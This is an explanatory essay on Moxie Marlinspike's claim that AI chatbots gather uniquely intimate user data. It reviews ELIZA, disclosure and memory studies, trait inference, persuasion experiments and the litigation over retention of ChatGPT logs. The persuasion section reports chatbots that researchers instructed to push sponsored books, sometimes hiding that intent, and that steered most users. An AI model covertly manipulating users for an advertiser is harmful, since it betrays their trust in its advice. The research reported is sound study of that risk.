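# Moxie Marlinspike's argument that AI chatbots gather uniquely intimate user data

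## What Marlinspike argues about conversations with AI assistants

Moxie Marlinspike is the pseudonym of an American cryptographer who created Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and was the first chief executive of the company that runs it. He and Trevor Perrin designed the app's encryption protocol, which also secures WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype, according to the Conversations with Tyler interview *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (November 2026). In December 2025 he launched Confer, an AI chat service whose conversations only the user can read. The free tier allows 20 messages a day and five active chats, and unlimited use costs $35 a month, as TechCrunch (2026) reported in *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*. Marlinspike therefore sells a remedy for the problem he describes. He may still be right about the problem,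 but his commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from other people and to be careful with claims about Confer's users that come only from him.

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI that uses a large language model (LLM) to converse with users. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and receives what users type. Marlinspike argues in "Confessions to a data lake", a post from December 2025, that people tell these programs things they never put into a search box, an email or a social media post, and that providers keep what they are told in a form they can read.

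Plaintext is data in readable form. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) recalls in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that before 2011, most devices connected to the cloud uploaded their data in plaintext, which left it open to hackers, civil subpoenas, government warrants and commercial use by the platforms. End-to-end encryption lets only the participants in a conversation read it, so the company in the middle carries scrambled text. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that Signal and WhatsApp operate on this assumption, with mathematical guarantees to support it.

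With ordinary AI assistants, the user's device encrypts a message for the journey, but the provider decrypts it on arrival because the model needs the readable text to answer. As heise online's *Confer* points out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can therefore read conversations if they need to, even where they have agreed not to train models on the content. A data lake is a large central store of raw data that a company keeps to analyse later for many purposes. The company may not have chosen those purposes when it collected the data, so someone typing a question today can't know them either.

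### The argument of the December 2025 post

Marlinspike begins from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who held that the form of a medium shapes behaviour, whatever its content. People learned from search engines to be terse. In *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging*, Goodin (2026) reports that Marlinspike contrasts search, a transaction in which users enter keywords and get links, with AI assistants, which users treat as a trusted confidant or a personal journal. A page of links gives users nothing to reply to, whereas an assistant answers in sentences, may ask what they meant, and can refer back to something from ten minutes ago. People ordinarily respond by saying more. Marlinspike's central claim is therefore that LLMs are the first technology that "actively invites confession".

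Marlinspike also thinks an interface should accurately show how the technology underneath it works. Signal's does, since it looks like a private conversation between two people and is one. ChatGPT and Claude look much the same, and Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* summarises his complaint that they feel like a private journal although the company can access the entries. In his view, an accurate interface would look like a group chat that included the user, the assistant, the provider's employees and business partners, hackers, advertisers, lawyers and governments.

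The group chat comparison is accurate about who might be able to read a conversation. But every member of a real group chat receives every message, while most people on Marlinspike's list will never see most conversations. The comparison also hides how much their chances of seeing one differ. An employee with access can look today, a lawyer needs a lawsuit, a hacker needs a break-in, and advertisers may not have access yet. How often anyone has actually looked has to be checked against the historical record.

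In his third and most original step, Marlinspike argues that people mostly share completed thoughts by email and on social media, but share unfinished ones with AI assistants. By the time someone posts an opinion or sends a letter of complaint, they have decided what they think and how they want to appear. Someone using an assistant may try out a position, doubt it, ask for the other side, or admit to not understanding something. The record then shows how they reason and where they are unsure, which is probably more useful than their conclusion to anyone hoping to change their mind.

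The contrast between the two media is only a tendency, and its strength depends on what people type. People also write long, muddled emails to their friends, and they ask assistants for spreadsheet formulas.

In the fourth step, Marlinspike turns to advertising and says that ads built on such a record would resemble a third party paying one's therapist. In the post's words, Confer exists to break "the feedback loop of your thoughts becoming targeted ads becoming thoughts". A provider might use the conversation only to choose a labelled ad to show beside the answer, or it might let the advertiser's payment influence the answer itself. The therapist comparison fits the second case exactly, because the user trusts the assistant's advice and can't tell that anyone has paid for it. Choosing an ad requires only the user's data, whereas influencing the answer requires a corrupted assistant, which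 could do harm even if the provider deleted every conversation daily.

Marlinspike explains why people don't protect themselves by comparing assistants to email. People had to learn what not to write in emails, and they did, but they have not yet learned this with assistants. If users adapt again, they may confide less after the early years, and the claim that assistants gather uniquely intimate data would weaken with time. Marlinspike could reply that this would be a loss too, because someone who leaves an embarrassing symptom out of a medical question gets a worse answer, while an email that omits whatever might look bad later is still usable.

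Suppose a bus driver has had two dizzy spells and has a medical exam coming up for her licence. She might type her worry into a search engine, email her manager about it, or discuss it with an AI assistant.

| Medium | What she writes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | "sudden dizziness causes", and later "bus licence medical dizzy spells" | An interest in a symptom and in a licensing rule. The search company has to guess whether the symptom is hers and whether she drives. |
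| Email to her manager | A request for Thursday morning off for a medical appointment | An appointment and its date. She has left out the symptom on purpose. |
| Chat with an assistant | She has had two spells this month, the second with passengers aboard. Her father had epilepsy. She has told nobody, the family can't pay the mortgage without her wages, and she wonders whether it would be very wrong to wait until after the medical. | Her job, symptoms and family history, the state of her finances, something she is hiding from her employer, and the fact that she has not made up her mind. |

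The search company might infer most of the chat's facts from months of queries tied to one account, but it would sometimes be wrong. In the chat, she states the facts and how they connect. The last item, her indecision about reporting the spells, hardly shows in the queries, and it is exactly where someone could influence her. The comparison with email depends heavily on the recipient. An email to her sister might have contained everything in the bottom row. In that case, the assistant adds a listener that is available at three in the morning, has no ties to her colleagues, and may ask a follow-up question.

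### What the later statements add

In the TechCrunch interview of January 2026, Marlinspike went further than he had in the post, saying that chat interfaces like ChatGPT "know more about people than any other technology before". This claim is about how much the operators already hold, rather than what the medium invites, and it is much harder to defend. A smartphone has its owner's location, photographs, contacts and messages, and for many people that must add up to more than a few months of chats. The narrower claim, that a chat contains a *kind* of information the phone mostly lacks, could be true even if the broader one is not. He also sharpened his comparison for advertising, saying it is "like someone paying your therapist to convince you to buy something".

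A March 2026 post about a collaboration between Confer and Meta shifted the emphasis from confessions to documents such as medical records, finances and correspondence. People share a blood test so that the assistant can interpret it, and they would do so even if they regarded the program as a glorified calculator, so McLuhan's ideas aren't needed to explain why they share it. Documents are less distinctive than confessions, though, because they are already held elsewhere: correspondence in an email account, statements at the bank, and blood tests at a hospital. An assistant can bring them together and make sense of them.

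Green described that danger eleven months before Marlinspike's first post. He wrote that AI was going to be "the biggest privacy story of the decade", because people would send far more private data off their devices, to systems able to turn it into compact and valuable summaries of their lives. His reasoning doesn't depend on people feeling that they are talking to a friend, so a reader who doubts the psychology in "Confessions to a data lake" could still share his concern.

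Marlinspike returned to the subject in an onstage conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, held in October 2026 and published the following month, and also attacked the way providers monitor chats for misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports him saying that users feel they are talking to an assistant that comes to know them as a friend, "but actually, it's a huge group chat with many, many more people". The chats end up in a data lake that providers use for training and analysis. He added that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", though he thought the large laboratories could build one.

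As Constantin reports it, Marlinspike's explanation for the confessions has also changed a little. He now says chatbots invite them because they feel private, whereas the December post stressed the form of dialogue. If people confide because of a false sense of privacy, Marlinspike's honest group-chat screen would make them more guarded, but if the back-and-forth of conversation is enough by itself, they might keep confiding even with the whole membership list in view. The oldest chatbot on record offers a little evidence on this, and also calls the word "first" into question.

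### ELIZA, sixty years earlier

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that looked for a keyword in the user's typed sentence and put it into a stock reply. "I am" followed by any phrase could become "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. If that failed, ELIZA replied "please go on" or "tell me more", which nudged the user into divulging another keyword, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life to Publicizing the Threat of AI*. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who leaves most of the talking to the client. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as saying he chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which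 one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues whom Weizenbaum invited to try ELIZA confessed problems in their lives and relationships, and that the sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how the program worked. He concluded, in words Berry quotes, that they were treating the computer as a person they could address "in intimate terms". His secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, typed a few sentences to it and then asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

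The evidence is anecdotal, and nearly all of it comes from Weizenbaum, who told the story often. For *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) went through the archive and found that the published dialogue with a depressed "young lady" exists in several versions and that someone had tidied it up for print. Later writers have often treated her and the secretary as the same person, and Berry and Ciston had wondered whether the women were composites. They accept, based on Weizenbaum's 1967 account, that a real secretary used the program, and in August 2024 they added that they were fairly sure of her name. Nobody counted how many users confided in the program or compared what they typed with what they wrote elsewhere.

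Even so, the anecdotes are enough to show that "first" is wrong in its plain sense. In the 1960s, people confided in a conversational program that didn't understand a word they typed. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research into human-machine conversation, not to invent the chatbot. The anecdotes do lend some support to the mechanism Marlinspike proposes, because if a couple of hundred lines of code could draw out confidences, the form of dialogue must account for a good deal of the effect. But DOCTOR was playing a therapist, and a therapist's questions invite confession in any medium, so ELIZA doesn't show whether a general-purpose assistant, which people mostly open to get something done, has the same effect.

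The secretary knew that Weizenbaum could read what she typed, and she wanted him out of the room before she went on. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, other users refused to let him record their exchanges because they were private. So dialogue made these people want to talk, but they still minded who was watching. That fits the November version of Marlinspike's argument at least as well as the December one. It also helps his argument that ChatGPT users, unlike Weizenbaum's, have nobody in view whom they could ask to leave.

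A narrower claim still holds. AI assistants are the first programs to invite confession from the general public on every subject, and the first whose operators can keep those confessions and have a machine search them for meaning. ELIZA's sessions left a paper printout, which a person would have had to read.

### What could be tested

Marlinspike's case contains three factual claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

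Marlinspike first claims that people disclose more to assistants than to older media. A count of sensitive chats can't establish this by itself, because people also make sensitive searches and send sensitive emails. The best evidence would compare the same people, or the same worries, across media. Second, he claims that the data is exposed. Technically this is hardly in dispute, since providers process chats in plaintext, but it remains an open question who has obtained conversations in practice, and with what consequences. Finally, he claims that the data gives its holder power to persuade. This goes well beyond the other two claims, because knowing that someone is undecided doesn't mean being able to change her mind. A test would have to show that messages built on someone's chats change more minds, or sell more, than messages built on the data that advertisers already have.

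Calling the data "uniquely" intimate depends on the first claim, but the case for encrypting chats does not. Even if conversations with assistants were only as revealing as email, they would still contain plenty that people want to keep from strangers, which is reason enough to protect them.

These claims rest on a value judgment, that privacy is what lets people think freely. The post describes Confer as a place to explore ideas "without your own thoughts potentially conspiring against you someday". Marlinspike has long held some form of this view. In an older interview with WIRED, which Bruce Schneier quotes in *Signal Adds Cryptocurrency Support*, he spoke of "a palpable difference in the feeling" of talking over Signal, knowing that nobody is listening. His example there was also a conversation with one's therapist. No study can settle how much that freedom is worth, or how to weigh it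 against the reasons a provider might have for looking at users' conversations.

A related empirical question is whether people write differently when they think someone may read their words. Marlinspike told Goodin that Confer's users had described "life-changing conversations", in part because they had not felt free to give ChatGPT the same information. These accounts can't show how common that feeling is, because they come from customers who sought out a private service and are relayed by the man who sells it. They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people were already holding things back from ChatGPT, at least some of them had learned the lesson of email, and the data lake contains fewer of their confessions than its critics suppose.

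## Studies of what people tell chatbots

The best-known count of ChatGPT messages suggests that people seldom confide in it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), by Aaron Chatterji and other economists at OpenAI and universities, used software to sort messages by topic. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the sample at over 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small" and contrasted it with other research that found therapy to be one of the main uses of chatbots.

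However, the software gave each message only one topic, and people also reveal a lot about themselves in messages filed under other topics. A message that describes a rash and asks which cream to buy, for example, would count as practical guidance. About 70% of consumer use is unrelated to work, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The later *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and centred on health and wellness in all four.

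### Personal details in donated chats

Researchers see more when users share their whole chat history. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the exchanges and found personal data in 22% of them and in 35% of conversations. In a check, its labels for personal data matched human ones 79% of the time.

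People disclosed personal data most often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, in over 35% of exchanges, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. This fits Marlinspike's idea of the chatbot as a confidant. But more than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails also contained personal data, which those tasks require, as when a cover letter has to say where the applicant has worked.

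Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages that users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. Jobs and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, habits and lifestyle 19%, mood, personality or state of mind 12%, physical health 4%, and sex and dating 2%. Most of this is ordinary background to a request for help, which a user might well include in an email.

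A small share of messages can still expose a large share of people, because each person sends many messages and needs to disclose something only once. If every message had an independent 1.9% chance of being about relationships or personal reflection, a user would have an even chance of having sent one after about 36 messages, and an 85% chance after 100. Real disclosures cluster among certain people and in bad weeks, so the true figures must be lower. The 22% of exchanges that Karnam and colleagues flagged were still spread widely enough that more than 90% of participants were disclosing something by the end of the study period. The United Nations University's title gives a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is nearly 48 million.

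These histories show little sign so far that users are learning to be careful with chatbots, as they did with email. In the study by Karnam and colleagues, the proportion of participants disclosing personal data rose from 60–70% in the early period to over 90%, and the kinds of data became more varied. Heavier use may explain part of the rise, since someone who writes more has more chances to disclose something. Zaman and Garimella found that the first half of a user's history contained 52% of the disclosures on average, so disclosure changed little over time. Both samples consist of people willing to give researchers their chats for money, who are probably less guarded than most.

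### The algorithmic self-portrait

ChatGPT's memory feature writes short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. These notes would be more useful than thousands of chats to anyone who wanted to understand a person quickly. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories of 80 people from the same pool of Prolific volunteers, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained their data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They found 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 participants.

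The paper and press accounts of it both report that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories unprompted, that 28% contained personal data, and that 52% contained psychological information.

The 96% figure comes from a search of users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", which appeared in only 84 cases. The listed phrases are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though it is very unlikely to have missed enough to change the overall result. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a rougher audit of 12,112 memories from 766 users, Garimella found that users had asked for only 0.6% of them.

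Columbia Journalism Review mistakenly describes the 28% as information that the GDPR classifies as sensitive. The figure covers personal data in the law's broad sense, which includes a person's name, and names appeared in 41% of those entries. The GDPR has a narrower "special category" for matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and only 7% of memories contained data of that kind. GPT-4o did the sorting here as well, and its labels matched the human checkers' 74% of the time, so both percentages are approximate.

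The 52% figure is an even looser measure, because Dash and colleagues counted a memory as psychological if it recorded an emotion, desire, intention, perception, belief, piece of knowledge or grasp of non-literal language. Desires accounted for 73% of the psychological memories. One of the paper's examples is that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Another is a user's fear of failure over career decisions, which is the kind of unfinished thought that Marlinspike worries about.

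The result is more troubling when counted by person rather than by memory. Of the 65 people with memories, 91% had personal data in them, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had health information. They averaged about 32 memories each. If the 7% of memories with sensitive data had been distributed at random, around 90% of these people would have had at least one, rather than 54%, so sensitive facts are concentrated among some users. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

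Garimella's larger audit, a first pass that used GPT-5 to label the memories, is more reassuring about the typical memory. About 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 84 memories, from 46 users, fell into the most sensitive group, which included addiction, domestic violence, financial distress and mental-health crises. One recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of foreclosure. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues, who had not taken part in the conversations. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10 in model fees, which suggests that the owner of a data lake could cheaply search it for people in trouble.

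The shares in these studies range from under 1% to over a third, mainly because the researchers were counting different things.

| Study | What it counted | Share of the text | Share of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | – |
| Karnam and colleagues | Any personal data under the GDPR | 22% of exchanges | Over 90% by the end |
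| Zaman and Garimella | Twenty kinds of personal information, including jobs and habits | 34.5% of messages | – |
| Dash and colleagues | Any personal data under the GDPR | 28% of memories | 91% |
| Dash and colleagues | Special-category data only | 7% of memories | 54% |
| Garimella | Crises, addiction, abuse and similar matters | 0.7% of memories | 6% |

Dash and colleagues also trained models to rewrite users' questions so that they no longer pointed to the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 questions, human judges found that the answers stayed useful about nine times in ten. Some of what people reveal to an assistant therefore does nothing to improve the answer. However, the rewritten question resembles a search query, and the provider can still see whose account it came from.

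### Chatbots compared with searches, messages and people

These studies do not show that people disclose more to assistants, because nobody appears to have compared how much the same people disclose in chats and in searches, emails or private messages. The existing evidence is indirect.

People revealed intimate details in web searches long before they used AI chatbots. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for researchers, replacing each username with a number. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, whose searches included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". AOL withdrew the file, but copies had already spread. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, acknowledges that search terms can expose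 things people would never tell friends, family or even doctors. It argues that chats are far more sensitive, but it did not measure the difference.

Arnold's case still shows one difference between searches and chats. Her searches on tremors and bipolar disorder looked like her own medical history, but she told the reporters that she often looked up conditions for anxious friends. In a chat, she would probably have mentioned that she was asking for a friend.

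Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how sensitive 14 kinds of information were. About 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats ranked above emails and social media posts, which supports Marlinspike's argument, but below texts and phone calls. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for records of websites visited, the closest thing to a search log that the paper compares with chats. Tran and colleagues suggest that one reason is that nearly all respondents used ChatGPT to look things up. The survey measured how people feel about their data, which may not match what they type.

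The same survey complicates Marlinspike's more recent explanation, that people confide because chatbots feel private. Respondents leaned toward doubting that their chats would stay private, averaging 40 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances, and 27% had sought mental health support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), by contrast, participants often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the chats seemed private and free of judgment. Participants who knew more about how companies handle their data were not reliably more worried or careful.

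The two findings are consistent if people think separately about privacy from people they know and privacy from companies. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who said a bot was safer than a human because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". This user was thinking of gossip. Weizenbaum's secretary likewise wanted him out of the room but seems not to have minded the machine. People may confide in an assistant because their friends, bosses and relatives can't hear, even though they vaguely assume that a company can. If so, Marlinspike's group-chat screen would mostly show them what they already suspect, unless it named someone they know.

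Whether a chatbot seems to remember its users may also affect what they tell it. One participant in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), an experiment on this question, wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". This is only one remark, but it suggests that people might say less to an assistant that visibly keeps notes.

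Some studies directly compare what people tell machines and human listeners, but in settings very different from typing to a chatbot alone. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on three experiments in which 114 people answered personal questions aloud from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. Researchers recorded them in a soundproof laboratory, and both machines followed a script. People might disclose much more to an assistant that can ask about a passing remark, or they might disclose less when nobody is there to be polite to.

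### What a model can work out

A chatbot provider can infer traits that users don't openly state. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users had openly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, guess each person's traits from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. Across 1,057 users, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For at least half of the users, it had settled on the right country and gender after reading 5% of the messages.

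Some guesses were easy, since anyone writing in Portuguese is likely to be Brazilian. But the model mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, and it recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. Guessing from stereotypes reduces the privacy of users who fit them and produces false profiles of the rest, which could be worse if a company relies on those profiles. Llama-3.3 is an old model by now, and a newer one might do better.

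Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users, which makes their study the closest yet to a direct comparison of chat and search. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses for age, education and voting preference, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income. YouTube searches scored 0.83 for religion, against 0.71 for chats. Most of the gaps are small for a sample of 212 people, only 38 of whom were women.

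The contest is a seriously flawed test of Marlinspike's claim because the researchers had already removed the plainest confessions from the chats. They also tested predictions of the demographic facts that advertisers have always collected, rather than what a user was ashamed of or which decision they kept putting off, which a chat ought to reveal best. The result does count against his broader statement that chat interfaces know more about people than any earlier technology.

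*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) shows that language models can infer private attributes even from data people never typed, in this case the advertisements a platform showed them. Chats may be better suited to identifying one individual, because small clues add up over months. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent combined hints about location, employer, research topic and publications in masked ChatGPT logs with public career histories, and correctly named the user. This was one successful case, from a group of at most 12 people.

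### Whether personal data helps to persuade

Marlinspike's comparison with a bribed therapist assumes that someone you confide in can sell you things more easily. Experiments have tested this with much less detailed data than a therapist would have.

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants who faced GPT-4 with these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a human. *When the machine remembers all about you*, by futurescouting, treats this result as a warning about chatbots with memory. Because the comparison is with human debaters, the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the facts. That advantage was smaller and not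 statistically significant, which suggests that the facts helped but doesn't show by how much.

In a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and compared models with and without personal data. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than one percentage point of opinion change. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with facts, had a much larger effect.

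The best evidence on advertising is a pair of experiments from early 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, in which one title in five was secretly marked as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Among those who talked to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

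A "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the rate to 40.7%, but very few people could then identify the books it had promoted. The effect was similar across five leading models. Participants who used the chatbot were about as willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar as those who used the search page, and most stood by that choice after learning about the trick.

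The experiments covered a single session, and the stakes were low because the books cost under $10 and nobody had to pay for them. But the chatbot steered most users without any stored history of them, so a corrupted assistant apparently doesn't need a large collection of personal data. It often tailored its pitch to what the person had just said, and conversations with more tailoring were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Making the alternatives less appealing, through caveats or a flat description, was more strongly associated with success. Encrypting the conversations would not prevent any of this if the assistant itself were set up to serve the advertiser.

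The findings on personal data conflict less than they seem to. A good argument or a confident recommendation works on many kinds of people, so knowing that a listener is a 40-year-old graduate adds little. A record of someone's doubts might add more, but none of these experiments gave the persuader one. The experiments also didn't let the persuader choose whom to approach, with what and when, which may be the main use of such a record. Salvi and colleagues picked their sponsored books at random and acknowledge that matching products to people could have a stronger effect. An advertiser with the bus driver's chats wouldn't need a cleverer argument for a loan if it could offer her one in the week she was frightened of losing her wages.

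A fair test would give the same assistant no data about one group of users, demographic facts about a second, and the full chat histories of a third, with that group's consent. The assistant would then decide what to offer each person and when. If the third group bought no more than the second, the most alarming part of Marlinspike's argument would be much weaker.

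## What has happened to stored conversations

By late 2026, contractors, lawyers, police and strangers on the internet had read real conversations with AI assistants. Advertisers could pay to have ads matched to conversations, but no one has shown that they had read any.

### The order to keep deleted chats

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. In 2025 a court suspended this practice for more than four months. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train language models. It and other news publishers wanted the output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism.

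In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats apart or anonymise them. By May the publishers had given her reason to think that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang (2025) wrote in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI still had not told her whether it would save any of them without an order. On 13 May she directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

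District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order also covered everyone else who had deleted a chat, including people who regretted what they had typed, though the judge's inference may well be true of a few users.

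According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Enterprise and university customers were exempt. Developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, which ordinary subscribers could not get, were also exempt because OpenAI never stored their data.

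OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to save new chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them small news sites. It also had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The order did not require OpenAI to give these chats to anyone. In October 2025 the company said only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, and that it would not turn them over "at this time".

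OpenAI blamed the publishers for invading its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, replied in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn’t be collecting all this data to begin with". The exemption for data that OpenAI never stored lends some support to his argument.

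### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The chats that the publishers' lawyers did receive came from OpenAI's ordinary logs. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI offered to search that sample and hand over only the chats that touched on the publishers' work. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), more than 99.99% of the 20 million had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats.

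Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample anyway, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that both judges thought chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. They also found that users were sufficiently protected by the reduced sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order limiting use of the material. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT users had submitted their words voluntarily. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with Marlinspike's complaint that the interface misleads people about who may read their chats.

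The lawyers could search the chats but could not copy or print irrelevant ones, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They may also have learned less than one would expect from 20 million chats, because OpenAI had blacked out so much that Wang called the sample "unusable", according to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026). But removing names can leave other clues to a person's identity, and these were complete conversations. In a California copyright case against Anthropic, a judge had ordered the company to produce 5 million records, each a single prompt with its answer. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports OpenAI's argument that whole conversations were more likely to expose private information. OpenAI also pointed out in a 2025 letter to the court that Anthropic had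 volunteered its 5 million records.

In their motion of July 2026, the publishers allege that OpenAI already held 78 million chats with identifying details removed, and had tools to search them, while it was telling the court that such searches were impractical. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI used the collection internally to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. If these accounts are correct, the collection is a data lake of the kind Marlinspike describes. OpenAI has answered that these copies come from the same body of conversations as the 20 million.

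The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after they sued, and kept deleting some after Wang's order. If they are right, OpenAI broke the order in a way that protected its users. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November.

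### Training on chats

In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Concentrix's *How your chatbot chats feed AI model training* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT improves through training on people's conversations "unless you opt out". Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings.

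Anthropic had previously kept consumer chats out of training unless users gave permission. In August 2025 it asked users whether it could train on their chats, in a pop-up window with the switch already on. It keeps chats for up to five years if users agree. If they refuse, it normally erases a chat within 30 days after they delete it. Google's Gemini saves activity for 18 months unless the user picks another period. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google can keep a copy, separated from the account, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

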